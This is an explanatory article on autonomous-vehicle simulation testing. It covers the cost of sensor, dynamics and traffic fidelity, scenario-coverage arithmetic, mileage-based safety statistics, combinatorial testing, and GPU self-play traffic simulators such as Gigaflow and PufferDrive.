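# Simulator Fidelity, Computing Cost and Scenario Coverage in Autonomous-Vehicle Testing

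## What a driving simulator computes and what each part costs

A driving simulator is a program that models roads, traffic and a car, and lets self-driving software drive that car. Developers use simulators to look for faults before new software reaches public roads, and to check after each change that old faults have not returned. Road testing comes closest to real conditions, but it is very expensive and cannot cover rare cases. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) gives these limits as the reason for the shift to simulated situations.

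A simulator that models light, tyres and the reactions of other drivers needs far more computing time per test than one that treats cars as rectangles moving along a map. City traffic produces more situations than any amount of computing time could cover, so developers have to choose which tests to run on the slower, more precise simulator.

### The driving system and the loop around it

Most self-driving software divides its work among modules. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end system replaces most or all of this chain with one neural network that turns sensor data into a path. The modular design was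 still more widespread in industry and research, according to *CARLA-Autoware-Bridge* (Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues, 2024). It makes testing easier because an engineer can feed the planner an object list without running perception, but faults that arise between modules appear only when the whole system runs.

The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle that the system under test drives. A simulator advances it, and everything around it, in small steps of simulated time. Each step has four parts:

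1. Update the traffic: move every other car, cyclist and pedestrian a little further.
2. Produce the sensor input: compute what the cameras, lidars and radars would record from the ego vehicle's position, or simply read out the true positions of nearby objects.
3. Run the driving system on that input and collect its commands.
4. Move the ego vehicle according to those commands and the equations of motion.

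The simulator then uses the ego vehicle's new position to compute the next step. This makes the simulation *closed-loop*, meaning that the ego vehicle's actions affect what happens next. When a recording is replayed, by contrast, the camera images stay the same even if the software under test would have braked. Some simulators run the parts of the loop as separate programs. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, has one each for the driver, renderer, traffic, controller and physics, and engineers can run them on different graphics processors.

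A simulator tracks simulated time separately from real time. *Car-STAGE* (Almutairi, LeBlanc and Kusari, 2025) describes how this works in CARLA, an open-source simulator that many researchers use. With a fixed time step, every frame advances the simulated clock by the same amount, however long the frame takes to compute. In synchronous mode, the simulator also waits for a signal from the test program before it starts the next frame, so a slow computer makes the run take longer but doesn't cause any data to be lost. The *real-time factor* is simulated time divided by computing time, so a 20-second scene that takes 100 seconds to compute has a factor of 0.2.

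### Three kinds of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator reproduces sensing, vehicle motion and the behaviour of other road users. An engineer can raise or lower each one independently. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026), for example, combines generated video for seven cameras with very simple motion. The car follows a "bicycle model", which merges the left and right wheels and ignores tyre slip, and a formula adjusts the surrounding drivers' speed to the gap ahead. A *low-fidelity simulator* supplies true object positions and uses simple motion equations. A *high-fidelity simulator* produces sensor data, detailed vehicle physics or both, so an engineer cannot tell from the label alone which faults it can expose.

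**Sensing** usually takes the most computing time. Kaljavesi and colleagues connected CARLA to Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured the simulator's frame rate on a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. The simulator ran at 41 frames per second with one 1280-by-720-pixel camera and at 18 with three Full-HD cameras. Each Full-HD camera after the first added 12 or 13 milliseconds to every frame. With lidar, the density of the scan affected the frame rate more than the number of devices did. Going from one lidar at 1,000 points per second to four lowered the rate from 101 to 70 frames per second, whereas raising the single lidar to a million points per second lowered it to 36. With four lidars at a million points per second each, the rate fell to 11. If a simulated second consists of 30 frames, that last set-up has a real-time factor of about 0.37.

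Simulating the physics of each sensor adds computation. *Challenges in Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Vijay and colleagues, 2022) describes the main effects: lens distortion, shadows and surface textures for cameras; rain and fog for lidar; and, for radar, waves that bounce several times and produce ghost objects. Simulators often trace rays to imitate radar because solving the radar equation in real time takes too much computation. Generative video models can replace conventional rendering, but they need a lot of computing power. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reached its top speed for four simultaneous camera views on 16 data-centre processors.

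Inefficient software can slow a simulator regardless of its fidelity. When Almutairi and colleagues recorded 2,000 frames through CARLA's standard Python interface, each additional camera added 1,500 to 2,000 seconds. After they moved sensor-data handling to parallel threads and postponed conversion to image files, each additional camera added about 50 seconds. A test that does not save every image avoids much of this delay anyway, but published speed comparisons can easily mix the time needed for realism with the time lost to inefficient software.

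Images also take computing time after the simulator has made them, because the perception software must process them. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) skips both image generation and perception for end-to-end systems by predicting the internal representation that the perception part of the network would have formed. The rest of the network continues from there. A step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. Because the perception part never runs on a simulated image, this kind of test cannot show how well it would handle new images. Piazzoni and colleagues describe a related shortcut for modular systems, the perception error model, which adds errors to the true object list, such as a missed pedestrian or a misplaced car. This tests how the planner handles bad perception, provided someone has measured realistic errors first.

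**Vehicle dynamics** take more computing time as the number of equations grows and the time steps get shorter. Physics often needs a finer step than images do. At 30 frames per second and 120 physics updates per second, the simulator makes four physics calculations per frame. Detailed dynamics for a single car still take fairly little computing time. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) modelled a race car with 35 state variables, including separate suspension at each wheel, tyre slip and aerodynamic forces. Each step took about 150 microseconds to compute and covered 800 microseconds of simulated time, so the physics ran roughly five times faster than real time. Simulating a thirtieth of a second this way takes about 6 milliseconds, half the time Kaljavesi and colleagues needed for an extra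 Full-HD camera, though on a different computer.

The benefit of a detailed vehicle model depends on how hard the car is driving. Sagmeister and colleagues simulated a real lap of the Monza circuit 30 times per model and compared the car's largest sideways deviation from its path with the recorded one. The full model was off by about 0.1 metres on average. Models with a cruder tyre formula, or with left and right wheels merged, were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, an error of more than 40 percent. For most simplifications, the error grew steeply towards the limit of grip. But near that limit, a 10 percent change in the assumed grip outweighed all the simplifications by a factor of more than 18. This suggests that a measured friction value matters more than a finer suspension model for a test of braking on ice, although results from a stiff race car at Monza in June may not apply to a robotaxi on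 a frozen street.

**The behaviour of other road users** takes longer to compute as their number grows and their decisions become more complex. CARLA's *Benchmarking Performance*, a documentation page with measurements from January 2021, gives frame rates for up to 250 vehicles. With physics and automatic traffic control both on, the simulator reached 98 frames per second with 10 vehicles, 15 with 100 and 6 with 250. Each vehicle added about two thirds of a millisecond to every frame. At 250 vehicles, the simulator reached 11 frames per second with physics alone and 12 with traffic control alone, so deciding where the cars should go took about as long as computing how they moved. The tests used an old graphics card, so the proportions are more informative than the absolute speeds.

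Using more computers increases the traffic a simulator can handle, but less than proportionally. *D-AWSIM* (Ito, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divided a simulator among three computers and assigned the ego vehicle's camera and lidar to different ones, because those sensors were the likely bottlenecks. The three computers could deliver data on 240 vehicles to the driving software within 100 milliseconds, twice the 120 vehicles in earlier work on one computer.

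The overall slowdown from higher fidelity varies widely. In *MultiDrive*, Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) ran one motion planner through the same 78 scenarios in a flat 2D simulator and in a 3D simulator with detailed physics. The 2D runs took 14 seconds on average and the 3D runs 182, a ratio of about 13. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) measured a ratio of only 4 with the same planner and the same two simulators, in a motorway lane change among other vehicles. For emergency braking with a different driving system and a different pair of simulators, the ratio was 1.8. The gap therefore depends on more than the choice of simulators. For instance, every run includes the driving software's own computing time, which a simpler simulator doesn't shorten.

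### Matching the question to the simulator

The three kinds of fidelity can be set separately, so a developer can use more computation for the one a test depends on and less for the others.

| Question | Sensing | Vehicle dynamics | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planner leave enough room when a car cuts in? | True object positions | Simple motion equations | Drivers who react to the ego vehicle |
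| Does the planner cope if perception loses a cyclist for half a second? | Object list with added errors | Simple motion equations | One scripted cyclist |
| Does perception detect a pedestrian in low-sun glare? | Camera images with realistic light | Simple motion equations | One scripted pedestrian |
| Does the car stop in time on ice? | True object positions | Tyre physics with measured friction | One fixed obstacle |
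| Does the complete system, from camera to brakes, avoid a collision? | Full sensor data | Detailed physics | Drivers who react to the ego vehicle |
| How does a robotaxi fleet change congestion in a district? | None | Very simple | Thousands of vehicles |

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) recommends simulators that don't model sensors for methods that need billions of steps, simulators that do model them where perception matters, and traffic simulators for whole road networks.

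Any simulator leaves some *sim-to-real gap*, a difference between how the system behaves in simulation and on the road. The 2D simulator that Kaufeld and colleagues used places the car exactly where the planner intended. In their 3D simulator, a controller has to follow the plan using throttle and steering, and the car strayed further from the plan in sharper turns. A planner that leaves little margin in a corner may therefore pass in 2D but leave its lane on the road.

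Developers narrow the gap by adding real hardware to the simulation. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's actual computers or sensors run against a simulated world. Piazzoni and colleagues give the example of a real camera pointed at a large display. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the whole car. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench that connects a car to CARLA and transmits steering and acceleration signals every 20 milliseconds. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) describes a variant in which the physical car drives normally while its virtual twin faces an emergency. These tests cannot run faster than real time because they use real hardware, and each needs its own equipment. Track tests add real tyres on real asphalt, with staged hazards. Road tests add members of the public, but developers have less control over what happens. Of all these methods,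 only pure software simulation lets developers run more tests simply by renting more computers.

### From a type of situation to a single test

A *scenario* is a short stretch of traffic with a defined road, starting state, other road users and conditions. Piazzoni and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the event in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario turns the description into parameters with ranges. For the pedestrian crossing, Sorokin and colleagues use three parameters: the speed of the ego vehicle, the distance at which the pedestrian starts to walk, and the pedestrian's speed. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter to one value, such as 40 kilometres per hour, 20 metres and 1.5 metres per second. A simulator can run a scenario only at this level. The number of parameters rises quickly with the complexity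 of the scene. In the same experiments, a car cutting in takes four parameters and a lane change on a busy motorway takes eleven.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. It limits which scenarios are relevant, so a service that never operates in snow does not need snow scenarios. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of scenarios, or of scenario types, that the developer has tested. A coverage figure means little unless the set is specified, because testing every pedestrian speed in steps of 0.5 metres per second gives full coverage of a coarse grid but poor coverage of a fine one. A *critical scenario* is one in which the system fails or comes close to failing, and most testing is meant to find such scenarios.

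### The budget

The relation between precision and quantity is a division:

number of runs = computing budget / cost per run

A run's machine time is the simulated duration times the number of machines it uses, divided by the real-time factor. Spreading runs over more machines gives results sooner but doesn't change the machine time per run. The formula omits the labour of building maps and 3D models, which can be considerable for a high-fidelity simulator.

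To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 1,000 machine-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, to test a pedestrian crossing that lasts 20 seconds. A low-fidelity simulator with a real-time factor of 10 needs 2 seconds per run, and a high-fidelity one with a factor of 0.2 needs 100. The developer can therefore do 1.8 million low-fidelity runs or 36,000 high-fidelity runs. With 50 values for each of the three parameters, the grid holds 125,000 concrete scenarios. The low-fidelity simulator could run all of them 14 times, while the high-fidelity one could run only 29 percent of them once.

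Repeating runs lowers that share further. Sagmeister and colleagues got different results from identical settings, partly because the modules of their driving software had no common clock, so they repeated each lap. If every scenario in the example needs five compute-intensive runs, coverage drops below 6 percent.

The developer can also combine the two. One low-fidelity pass over the whole grid takes 250,000 seconds, as long as 2,500 high-fidelity runs, and leaves time for 33,500 high-fidelity runs on the scenarios that looked most dangerous. The low-fidelity pass may not select the right scenarios, because a simulator that doesn't model missed detections or sliding tyres cannot produce the failures that begin with them.

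## Why testing every urban scenario is infeasible

The pedestrian crossing in the budget example has three parameters, few enough for a fast simulator to run the whole grid. Most city traffic takes more parameters to describe, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parameters. If a scenario has d parameters and the developer tries k values of each, then:

number of concrete scenarios = k × k × ... × k (d times) = k^d

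### The count for three scenarios

Sorokin and colleagues measured average run times on one machine for the pedestrian crossing, the cut-in and the motorway lane change. With ten values per parameter, their high-fidelity simulators would need this long to run every combination:

| Scenario | Parameters | Concrete scenarios | Time per run | Time for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |
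| Cut-in | 4 | 10,000 | 28 seconds | 3 days |
| Lane change | 10 | 10 billion | 320 seconds | 100,000 years |

The run times include some overhead from the program that chose the tests. For the lane change, the researchers list eleven parameters but give ten in their search settings, and the table uses ten. Three of the eleven take whole numbers: two to four other vehicles, two to five lanes, and 100 seeds for the random behaviour of the other drivers. If each of the other eight parameters takes ten values, the full grid has 120 billion scenarios and would take 1.2 million years to run.

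A faster simulator helps little. A lane change took 80 seconds on the low-fidelity simulator, a quarter of the time it took on the high-fidelity one, so 10 billion runs would still take about 25,000 years. A speed-up reduces the total time by a fixed factor, but each added parameter multiplies it by k, the number of values per parameter. With ten values per parameter, a millionfold speed-up offsets only six more parameters.

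A coarser grid saves more computing time. With five values per parameter, the ten-parameter lane change has 9.8 million combinations, which 1,000 machines could run in 36 days. However, the gaps between tested values are wider. Five evenly spaced speeds from 10 to 50 kilometres per hour are 10 apart, and because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car needs 78 percent more road to brake from 40 than from 30. The grid would miss a failure that occurs only between 33 and 38. Doubling the number of values per parameter from ten to twenty, however, multiplies the number of combinations by 1,024. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that the choice of spacing is arbitrary.

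### What a city junction adds

The motorway scenario has few parameters because all the other vehicles share one maximum speed and one random seed. At a city junction, road users come from different directions and behave differently, so each needs its own parameters. Four per road user would be a modest number: where it starts, how fast it moves, which way it goes and when it sets off. Two cars, a cyclist and two pedestrians then need 20 parameters, which gives 10^20 combinations at ten values each, and every further road user multiplies the total by 10,000. This total excludes traffic lights, weather and obstructions such as a van parked in front of the crossing. Researchers working with MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, used 461 numbers to describe a scenario. Even with only two possible values for each, the number of combinations has 139 digits.

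Junctions also vary. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, treat road layout as a separate dimension of coverage, because varying the traffic cannot make up for a missing type of road. They note that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain two roundabouts in total, so a developer who picks routes at random will rarely test the system on one.

Even a complete list of starting states would leave out much of what can happen, because road users react to one another. Li and colleagues describe traffic as a sequence of steps. Write q for the state of the ego vehicle (its position, speed and so on) and s for the state of everyone else. At each step:

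next q = π_e(q, s)

next s = π_o(q, s)

Here π_e stands for the driving software and π_o for the behaviour of the other road users. Both depend on q and s together. If the ego vehicle edges forward, an oncoming driver may brake and give a pedestrian time to cross, so the ego vehicle has to stop again.

If two other drivers each choose once a second, for ten seconds, whether to brake, hold their speed or accelerate, a single starting state leads to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of decisions. Many of these sequences are implausible and many end the same way, but a simulator with one fixed driver model runs only one of them. Changing either the driver model or the driving software changes the scenarios that the same starting states produce, so a list of starting states is complete only for one version of each.

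Developers can remove the reactions by giving the other vehicles fixed paths, but those vehicles may then drive straight into the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues cite a test method with random starting states and constant speeds in which the scripted vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Reactive vehicles can also cause most of the accidents, as they did in 151 of 192 cases with AV-Fuzzer, a test generator whose vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues recommend fixed paths only where the ego vehicle has to give way, since the others may then ignore it. Fixed paths therefore work for a merge onto a priority road, but not for a narrow gap where two drivers have to work out who goes first. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead describes EVITA, a generator meant to produce many types of interaction among several self-driving cars.

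### The same problem in miles

A developer could rely on the scenarios that arise in real traffic instead of listing them, and drive until the record shows that the car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take. Their benchmark is the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which corresponds to 32,719 deaths that year.

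The easiest case is a test without a single death. If F is the probability of a fatality in any one mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. For 95 percent confidence, n has to be so large that a car with the human fatality rate would get that far without a death only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With a fatality rate F of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. That distance is a lower bound because it assumes no fatalities. If one occurs, the general version of the formula gives about 435 million miles.

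Estimating the fatality rate itself takes much longer. With x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so getting within 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. A safer car would need an even longer test because deaths would be rarer. Less severe events require fewer miles. By the zero-failure formula, 3.9 million miles suffice for the rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for the rate of reported crashes.

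*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, but this barely affects these two figures. The 275 million miles come from an exact formula. The second calculation involves 96 deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only above 30 events. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would have to drive just as many miles.

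Simulation could supply the miles faster. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles take 11 million hours of driving. A high-fidelity simulator with a real-time factor of 0.2 would need 55 million machine-hours, or about 6,300 years on one machine. A low-fidelity simulator with a factor of 10 would need 1.1 million machine-hours, which 1,000 machines could deliver in 46 days. Covering the distance is therefore feasible, but the 275-million-mile figure applies to simulated driving only if dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary traffic, are as common in the simulator as on the road, and if the software fails in them as it would in real driving. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly calls for manufacturers that advertise simulated mileage to explain how those miles correspond to real driving and which situations they covered.

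All these figures assume that the probability of failure per mile stays the same throughout the test. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates break this assumption. An update meant to improve merging may also change how the car approaches a crossing, especially if engineers retrain a neural network that handles both. Miles driven with the old version are then only indirect evidence about the new one. If the developer in RAND's example released new software every month, the 100 cars would cover 1.8 million miles between releases, less than 1 percent of the 275 million. The scenario grids have the same weakness, since an updated planner may fail scenarios that the previous version passed.

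Developers can still use the old evidence. Bayesian statistics lets them include what they already know about the car as a starting assumption, which can reduce the number of new miles needed. Zhao and colleagues warn that the result is only as good as that assumption. Here, the assumption is about how much the update changed, which is still in doubt.

### How much neighbouring scenarios have in common

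The counts so far overstate how many tests are needed, because they treat every combination as a separate unknown. A car that stops for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second will usually stop for one walking at 1.6. Likewise, Kaufeld and colleagues could have learned from a handful of turns, without running a whole grid, that the car strays further from its plan in sharper turns.

Many combinations also contain no danger. Li and colleagues give the example of a merge in which both cars travel at the same constant speed and can collide only if they are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they cannot collide, even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. On a grid with ten starting distances for each car, from 10 to 100 metres, a collision is impossible in 72 of the 100 combinations, so passing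 those tests is no evidence that the driving software is good.

A developer could save still more runs by testing only the hardest cases. In a merge, the task gets harder as the approaching car starts closer and as the queue ahead leaves less room. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard test implies that it passes all easier ones. A border then separates the tests it passes from those it fails. On a 10-by-10 grid of tests, a developer who follows this border from one corner can find all of it in at most 19 runs instead of 100.

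Li and colleagues tested this rule on eight open-source autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end, in merges, lane changes and two types of junction. Five of the eight broke it, with safety failures in easier cases after coping with harder ones. Where such failures occurred, they made up between 1.7 and 7.3 percent of the test cases. Much more often, the autopilots failed near the border, where they had to choose between waiting and going and overestimated how quickly they could get across. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight failed this way in 47 to 72 percent of the test cases, although these shares are a poor guide to ordinary driving because the researchers concentrated their tests around the border.

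The results support spending most runs near the border, where most failures occurred, but not skipping the rest. An inference that is wrong in a few percent of cases is useful for finding faults, but far too unreliable to show that a car is as safe as a human driver, who is involved in a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles.

### Testing combinations of a few parameters

*Combinatorial testing*, or *t-way testing*, reduces the number of tests by assuming that a failure depends on only a few parameters at a time. It does not require neighbouring scenarios to behave alike. The developer picks a number t and builds a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once. When t = 2, this is called pairwise testing.

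Take three conditions that can each be present or absent: rain, darkness and a cyclist. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Rain | Darkness | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Test 2 therefore exposes a fault that occurs whenever the car meets a cyclist in the dark, but no test exposes a fault that occurs only when the car meets a cyclist in the dark and in the rain.

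The savings grow with the number of parameters, because each test covers many combinations at once. Ten on/off parameters can be set in 1,024 ways. There are 120 groups of three parameters, each with eight combinations of values, which makes 960 triples to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one from each group. NIST's 2010 guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* shows a set of 13 tests that covers all 960.

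With ten values per parameter, the sets are larger. Grömping, in *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* (2025), gives the general definition, from which a minimum follows: any t parameters have 10^t combinations of values, and one test can cover only one of them, so the set needs at least 10^t tests. Applied to the lane change with ten parameters and 320 seconds per run, this gives:

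| Combinations covered | Minimum number of tests | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100 | 9 hours |
| All triples | 1,000 | 4 days |
| All groups of four | 10,000 | 37 days |
| All groups of six | 1 million | 10 years |
| All ten parameters | 10 billion | 100,000 years |

The smallest set that works is usually bigger than this minimum, and for many problem sizes nobody knows how big it is. But adding parameters requires relatively few extra tests. According to NIST, the number of tests grows in proportion to v^t × log n, where v is the number of values and n the number of parameters. Going from 10 parameters to 20 raises the number of tests by about 30 percent, while the full grid becomes 10 billion times larger.

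The method tests every combination of t listed values, so at least one test triggers any fault that depends on no more than t parameters and appears at those values. NIST bases its confidence in small t on failure records from ordinary software, including a browser, a server, medical devices and a NASA database. In the NASA database, single values triggered 67 percent of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93 percent, and combinations of up to three triggered 98 percent. None of the failures NIST studied depended on more than six parameters. Pairwise testing alone may miss 10 to 40 percent of faults, or more.

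Traffic fits this pattern less well than a browser does. Whether two cars meet at a merge point depends on each car's distance and speed, so four parameters have to match. A pairwise test set includes such a match only by chance. The parameters are also continuous, so tests can miss a fault between two grid values, however large t is. The coverage guarantee applies only to starting values and not to the reactions that follow.

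Test engineers have adapted combinatorial testing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure that first covers combinations of value ranges, then draws exact values from each range according to how often they occur in real traffic. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts recorded simulation drives by categories such as interaction type, risk level and failure type, then checks which pairs of categories have occurred. Counting pairs after the simulation has run takes other road users' reactions into account, but somebody still has to choose the categories. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats an earlier criticism that combinatorial testing offers no systematic way to decide what counts as meaningful coverage.

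Nor does complete t-way coverage give the probability of a crash. Zhao and colleagues define that probability by weighting each scenario by its frequency in traffic:

probability of failure per scenario = sum of the frequencies of all scenarios in which the car fails

A grid or a t-way set gives a rare combination as much weight as a common one. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing a few that cause failures often.

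### Scenario types that nobody has listed

A method that starts from a list of parameters can test only what is on the list. The pedestrian in the three-parameter crossing walks at a constant speed. A finer grid adds speeds, but it never produces a pedestrian who turns back halfway to pick up a dropped phone, or a mattress that slides off a lorry. Someone has to think of such events or see them happen before they can be tested.

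*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports scenario coverage as a recurring concern. Participants found rare and previously unseen situations hard to anticipate, and knew of no established way to tell when they had covered enough. The concern is greatest for systems that learn from data, because their behaviour may vary in conditions missing from both development and testing. Some participants doubted that existing scenario databases capture the variety of real traffic. One described continuously expanding the collection with road recordings and generated scenarios.

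Road recordings contain situations nobody thought of, but these situations accumulate slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 unlisted types of dangerous situation, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. Yet after 100 million miles, it will not have met about 370 of the 1,000 types. After 300 million miles, about 50 will still be missing.

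A search program or a generative model can produce scenarios that no fleet has encountered. A participant in the multi-company study cautioned that critical scenarios made this way can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. When a car fails in such a scenario, engineers have to decide whether the fault is in the car or the scenario, and if nobody has seen the situation before, they have no recording to compare it with.

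## GPUDrive and Gigaflow, which simulate traffic without sensors

GPUDrive and Gigaflow don't produce images, so they can simulate thousands of traffic scenes at once on one graphics processor. Researchers built them to train driving software through *self-play*, in which copies of one neural network (the *policy*) control the road users in a scene. Training rewards the policy for reaching destinations and penalizes it for collisions, and the policy improves by trial and error over billions of steps. The simulators can also test a planner, and the trained policies can serve as traffic in other tests.

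Both simulators represent each road user as a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed, and move it according to a bicycle model. The driving policy receives a list of nearby rectangles and road points instead of images. The simulator therefore does the same simple arithmetic for every road user, which suits a graphics processor.

Collision checks could still slow the simulation, because 150 vehicles form 11,175 pairs. GPUDrive uses a tree of nested boxes to rule out distant pairs. It also drops redundant points from straight road lines, which reduces the number of points by a factor of 10 to 15. Gigaflow divides the map into cells and compares only vehicles in the same cell. It registers collisions but does not calculate the impact.

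### What GPUDrive counts as a step

Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, report more than a million steps per second. A step here means that one road user advances by one time step, so moving a scene with 50 road users forward once counts as 50 steps:

agent steps per second = time steps × road users in all scenes / seconds elapsed

GPUDrive's peak speed was 2.3 million steps per second, but that total includes parked cars. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of short recorded drives, and contain on average about 11 road users that have to move to reach their goal. Counting only those road users, the peak was about 200,000 steps per second. The recordings have ten time steps per second, so this amounts to 20,000 hours of driving per GPU-hour, or roughly 200 nine-second scenes per second.

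Older simulators were slower or handled fewer scenes at once. Nocturne, which runs on ordinary processors, reached at most 15,000 steps per second. Waymo's Waymax, which also replays recorded scenes on graphics processors, ran out of memory beyond 16 parallel scenes in Kazemkhani and colleagues' tests.

### Gigaflow's distance and cost

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. It ran 38,400 scenes in parallel on eight NVIDIA A100 processors, with up to 150 road users in each. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in just under ten days and used 1,900 GPU-hours. The researchers estimated a cost of under $5 per million kilometres at public cloud prices, so the whole run would cost about $8,000.

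Gigaflow computed 4.4 billion agent steps per hour, each covering 0.3 seconds:

4.4 billion × 0.3 seconds = 1.32 billion seconds ≈ 367,000 hours of driving

367,000 hours / 8 processors ≈ 46,000 hours of driving per GPU-hour

The speed comes entirely from running scenes side by side. The simulator computed 1.2 million steps per second for about 2.6 million road users, so each road user advanced by 0.3 seconds roughly every 2.2 seconds. A single scene therefore ran at about a seventh of real-time speed, including the time spent on training.

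Simulating 7.2 million kilometres per hour, the eight processors would cover the 275 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's calculation in 61 hours, for about $2,200. But this distance is the total for all road users, which are all controlled by the same small network. A developer who adds one car running different software to each scene can count only that car's kilometres, and must also pay for that software's computing time.

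### What PufferDrive and Pictura changed

PufferDrive, an open-source successor, runs the traffic calculations on CPU cores and leaves the GPU to run the policy. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used it to train two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, each for 8 to 10 days on one NVIDIA B200. A simple network collected 630 years of driving, while a transformer with about as many parameters collected 57. The traffic was equally simple in both cases, so the 11-fold difference came from the choice of network.

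*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) adds pedestrians, cyclists, walls and a crude camera view to PufferDrive. It draws road users as coloured boxes, traffic lights as discs and lane markings as lines, without textures or lighting. Each road user has four cameras, with a default resolution of 96 by 54 pixels. One H100 processor can handle up to 500,000 agent steps, or two million images, per second.

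Drawing the images takes a small part of the training time. In a benchmark on one H100, a round of training at the default resolution took 10.4 seconds, of which drawing took 1.1. With 16 times as many pixels, the round took 34.6 seconds, mostly because the time to run and update the policy rose from 2.1 to 23.5 seconds. Drawing time rose to 3.9 seconds. In full training on 32 processors, throughput fell from about 1.5 million steps per second at the lowest resolution to 284,000 at the highest.

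Speed also depends on the rendering method. Rendering the same scenes with Madrona, the engine on which GPUDrive is built, took Yin and colleagues 13.3 seconds per round instead of 1.1. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes another extension of PufferDrive with camera views, which reaches 50,000 agent steps per second on one processor.

The table converts these rates into hours of driving. The processors differ, so the rows show orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

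| Simulator | What the policy receives | Processor | Driving hours per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUDrive, without training | Object list | Not comparable | 20,000 |
| Gigaflow | Object list | A100 | 46,000 |
| PufferDrive, simple network | Object list | B200 | 23,000 to 29,000 |
| PufferDrive, transformer | Object list | B200 | 2,100 to 2,600 |
| Pictura, default resolution | Four small images | H100 | 4,100 |
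| Pictura, highest resolution | Four larger images | H100 | 890 |

Gigaflow's lead comes partly from its long time step of 0.3 seconds. The other simulators use steps of 0.1 seconds, so they need three times as many to simulate the same hour. With Gigaflow's longer step, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres between decisions.

### What these simulators can test

Simulators without sensors are useful for testing how a car plans in traffic, such as whether it finds a gap, merges when lanes close, or gets through a junction where several drivers want to go first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a motorway and let the policy control every car. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. Replaying recorded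 traffic cannot test this, because the recorded cars do not make room for the car being tested.

Like other simulators that supply true positions, GPUDrive and Gigaflow cannot reveal missed detections or sensor faults. Gigaflow adds noise to what its agents observe, but this noise covers only the errors its designers included. GPUDrive offers a simple simulated lidar that traces rays to boxes of fixed height. This lidar reproduces blocked views, but it also misses cars that a real sensor would see over another car's bonnet.

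Perfect object lists can also make a planner look safer than it is. Yin and colleagues compared how two policies approached blind corners. One was trained on Pictura's images and the other on object lists, which include road users hidden behind buildings. The image-trained policy slowed down whether or not a car was coming. The list-trained policy accelerated when the hidden road was empty, because it had information that no driver would have. A test that gives the planner true positions would count this as safe driving.

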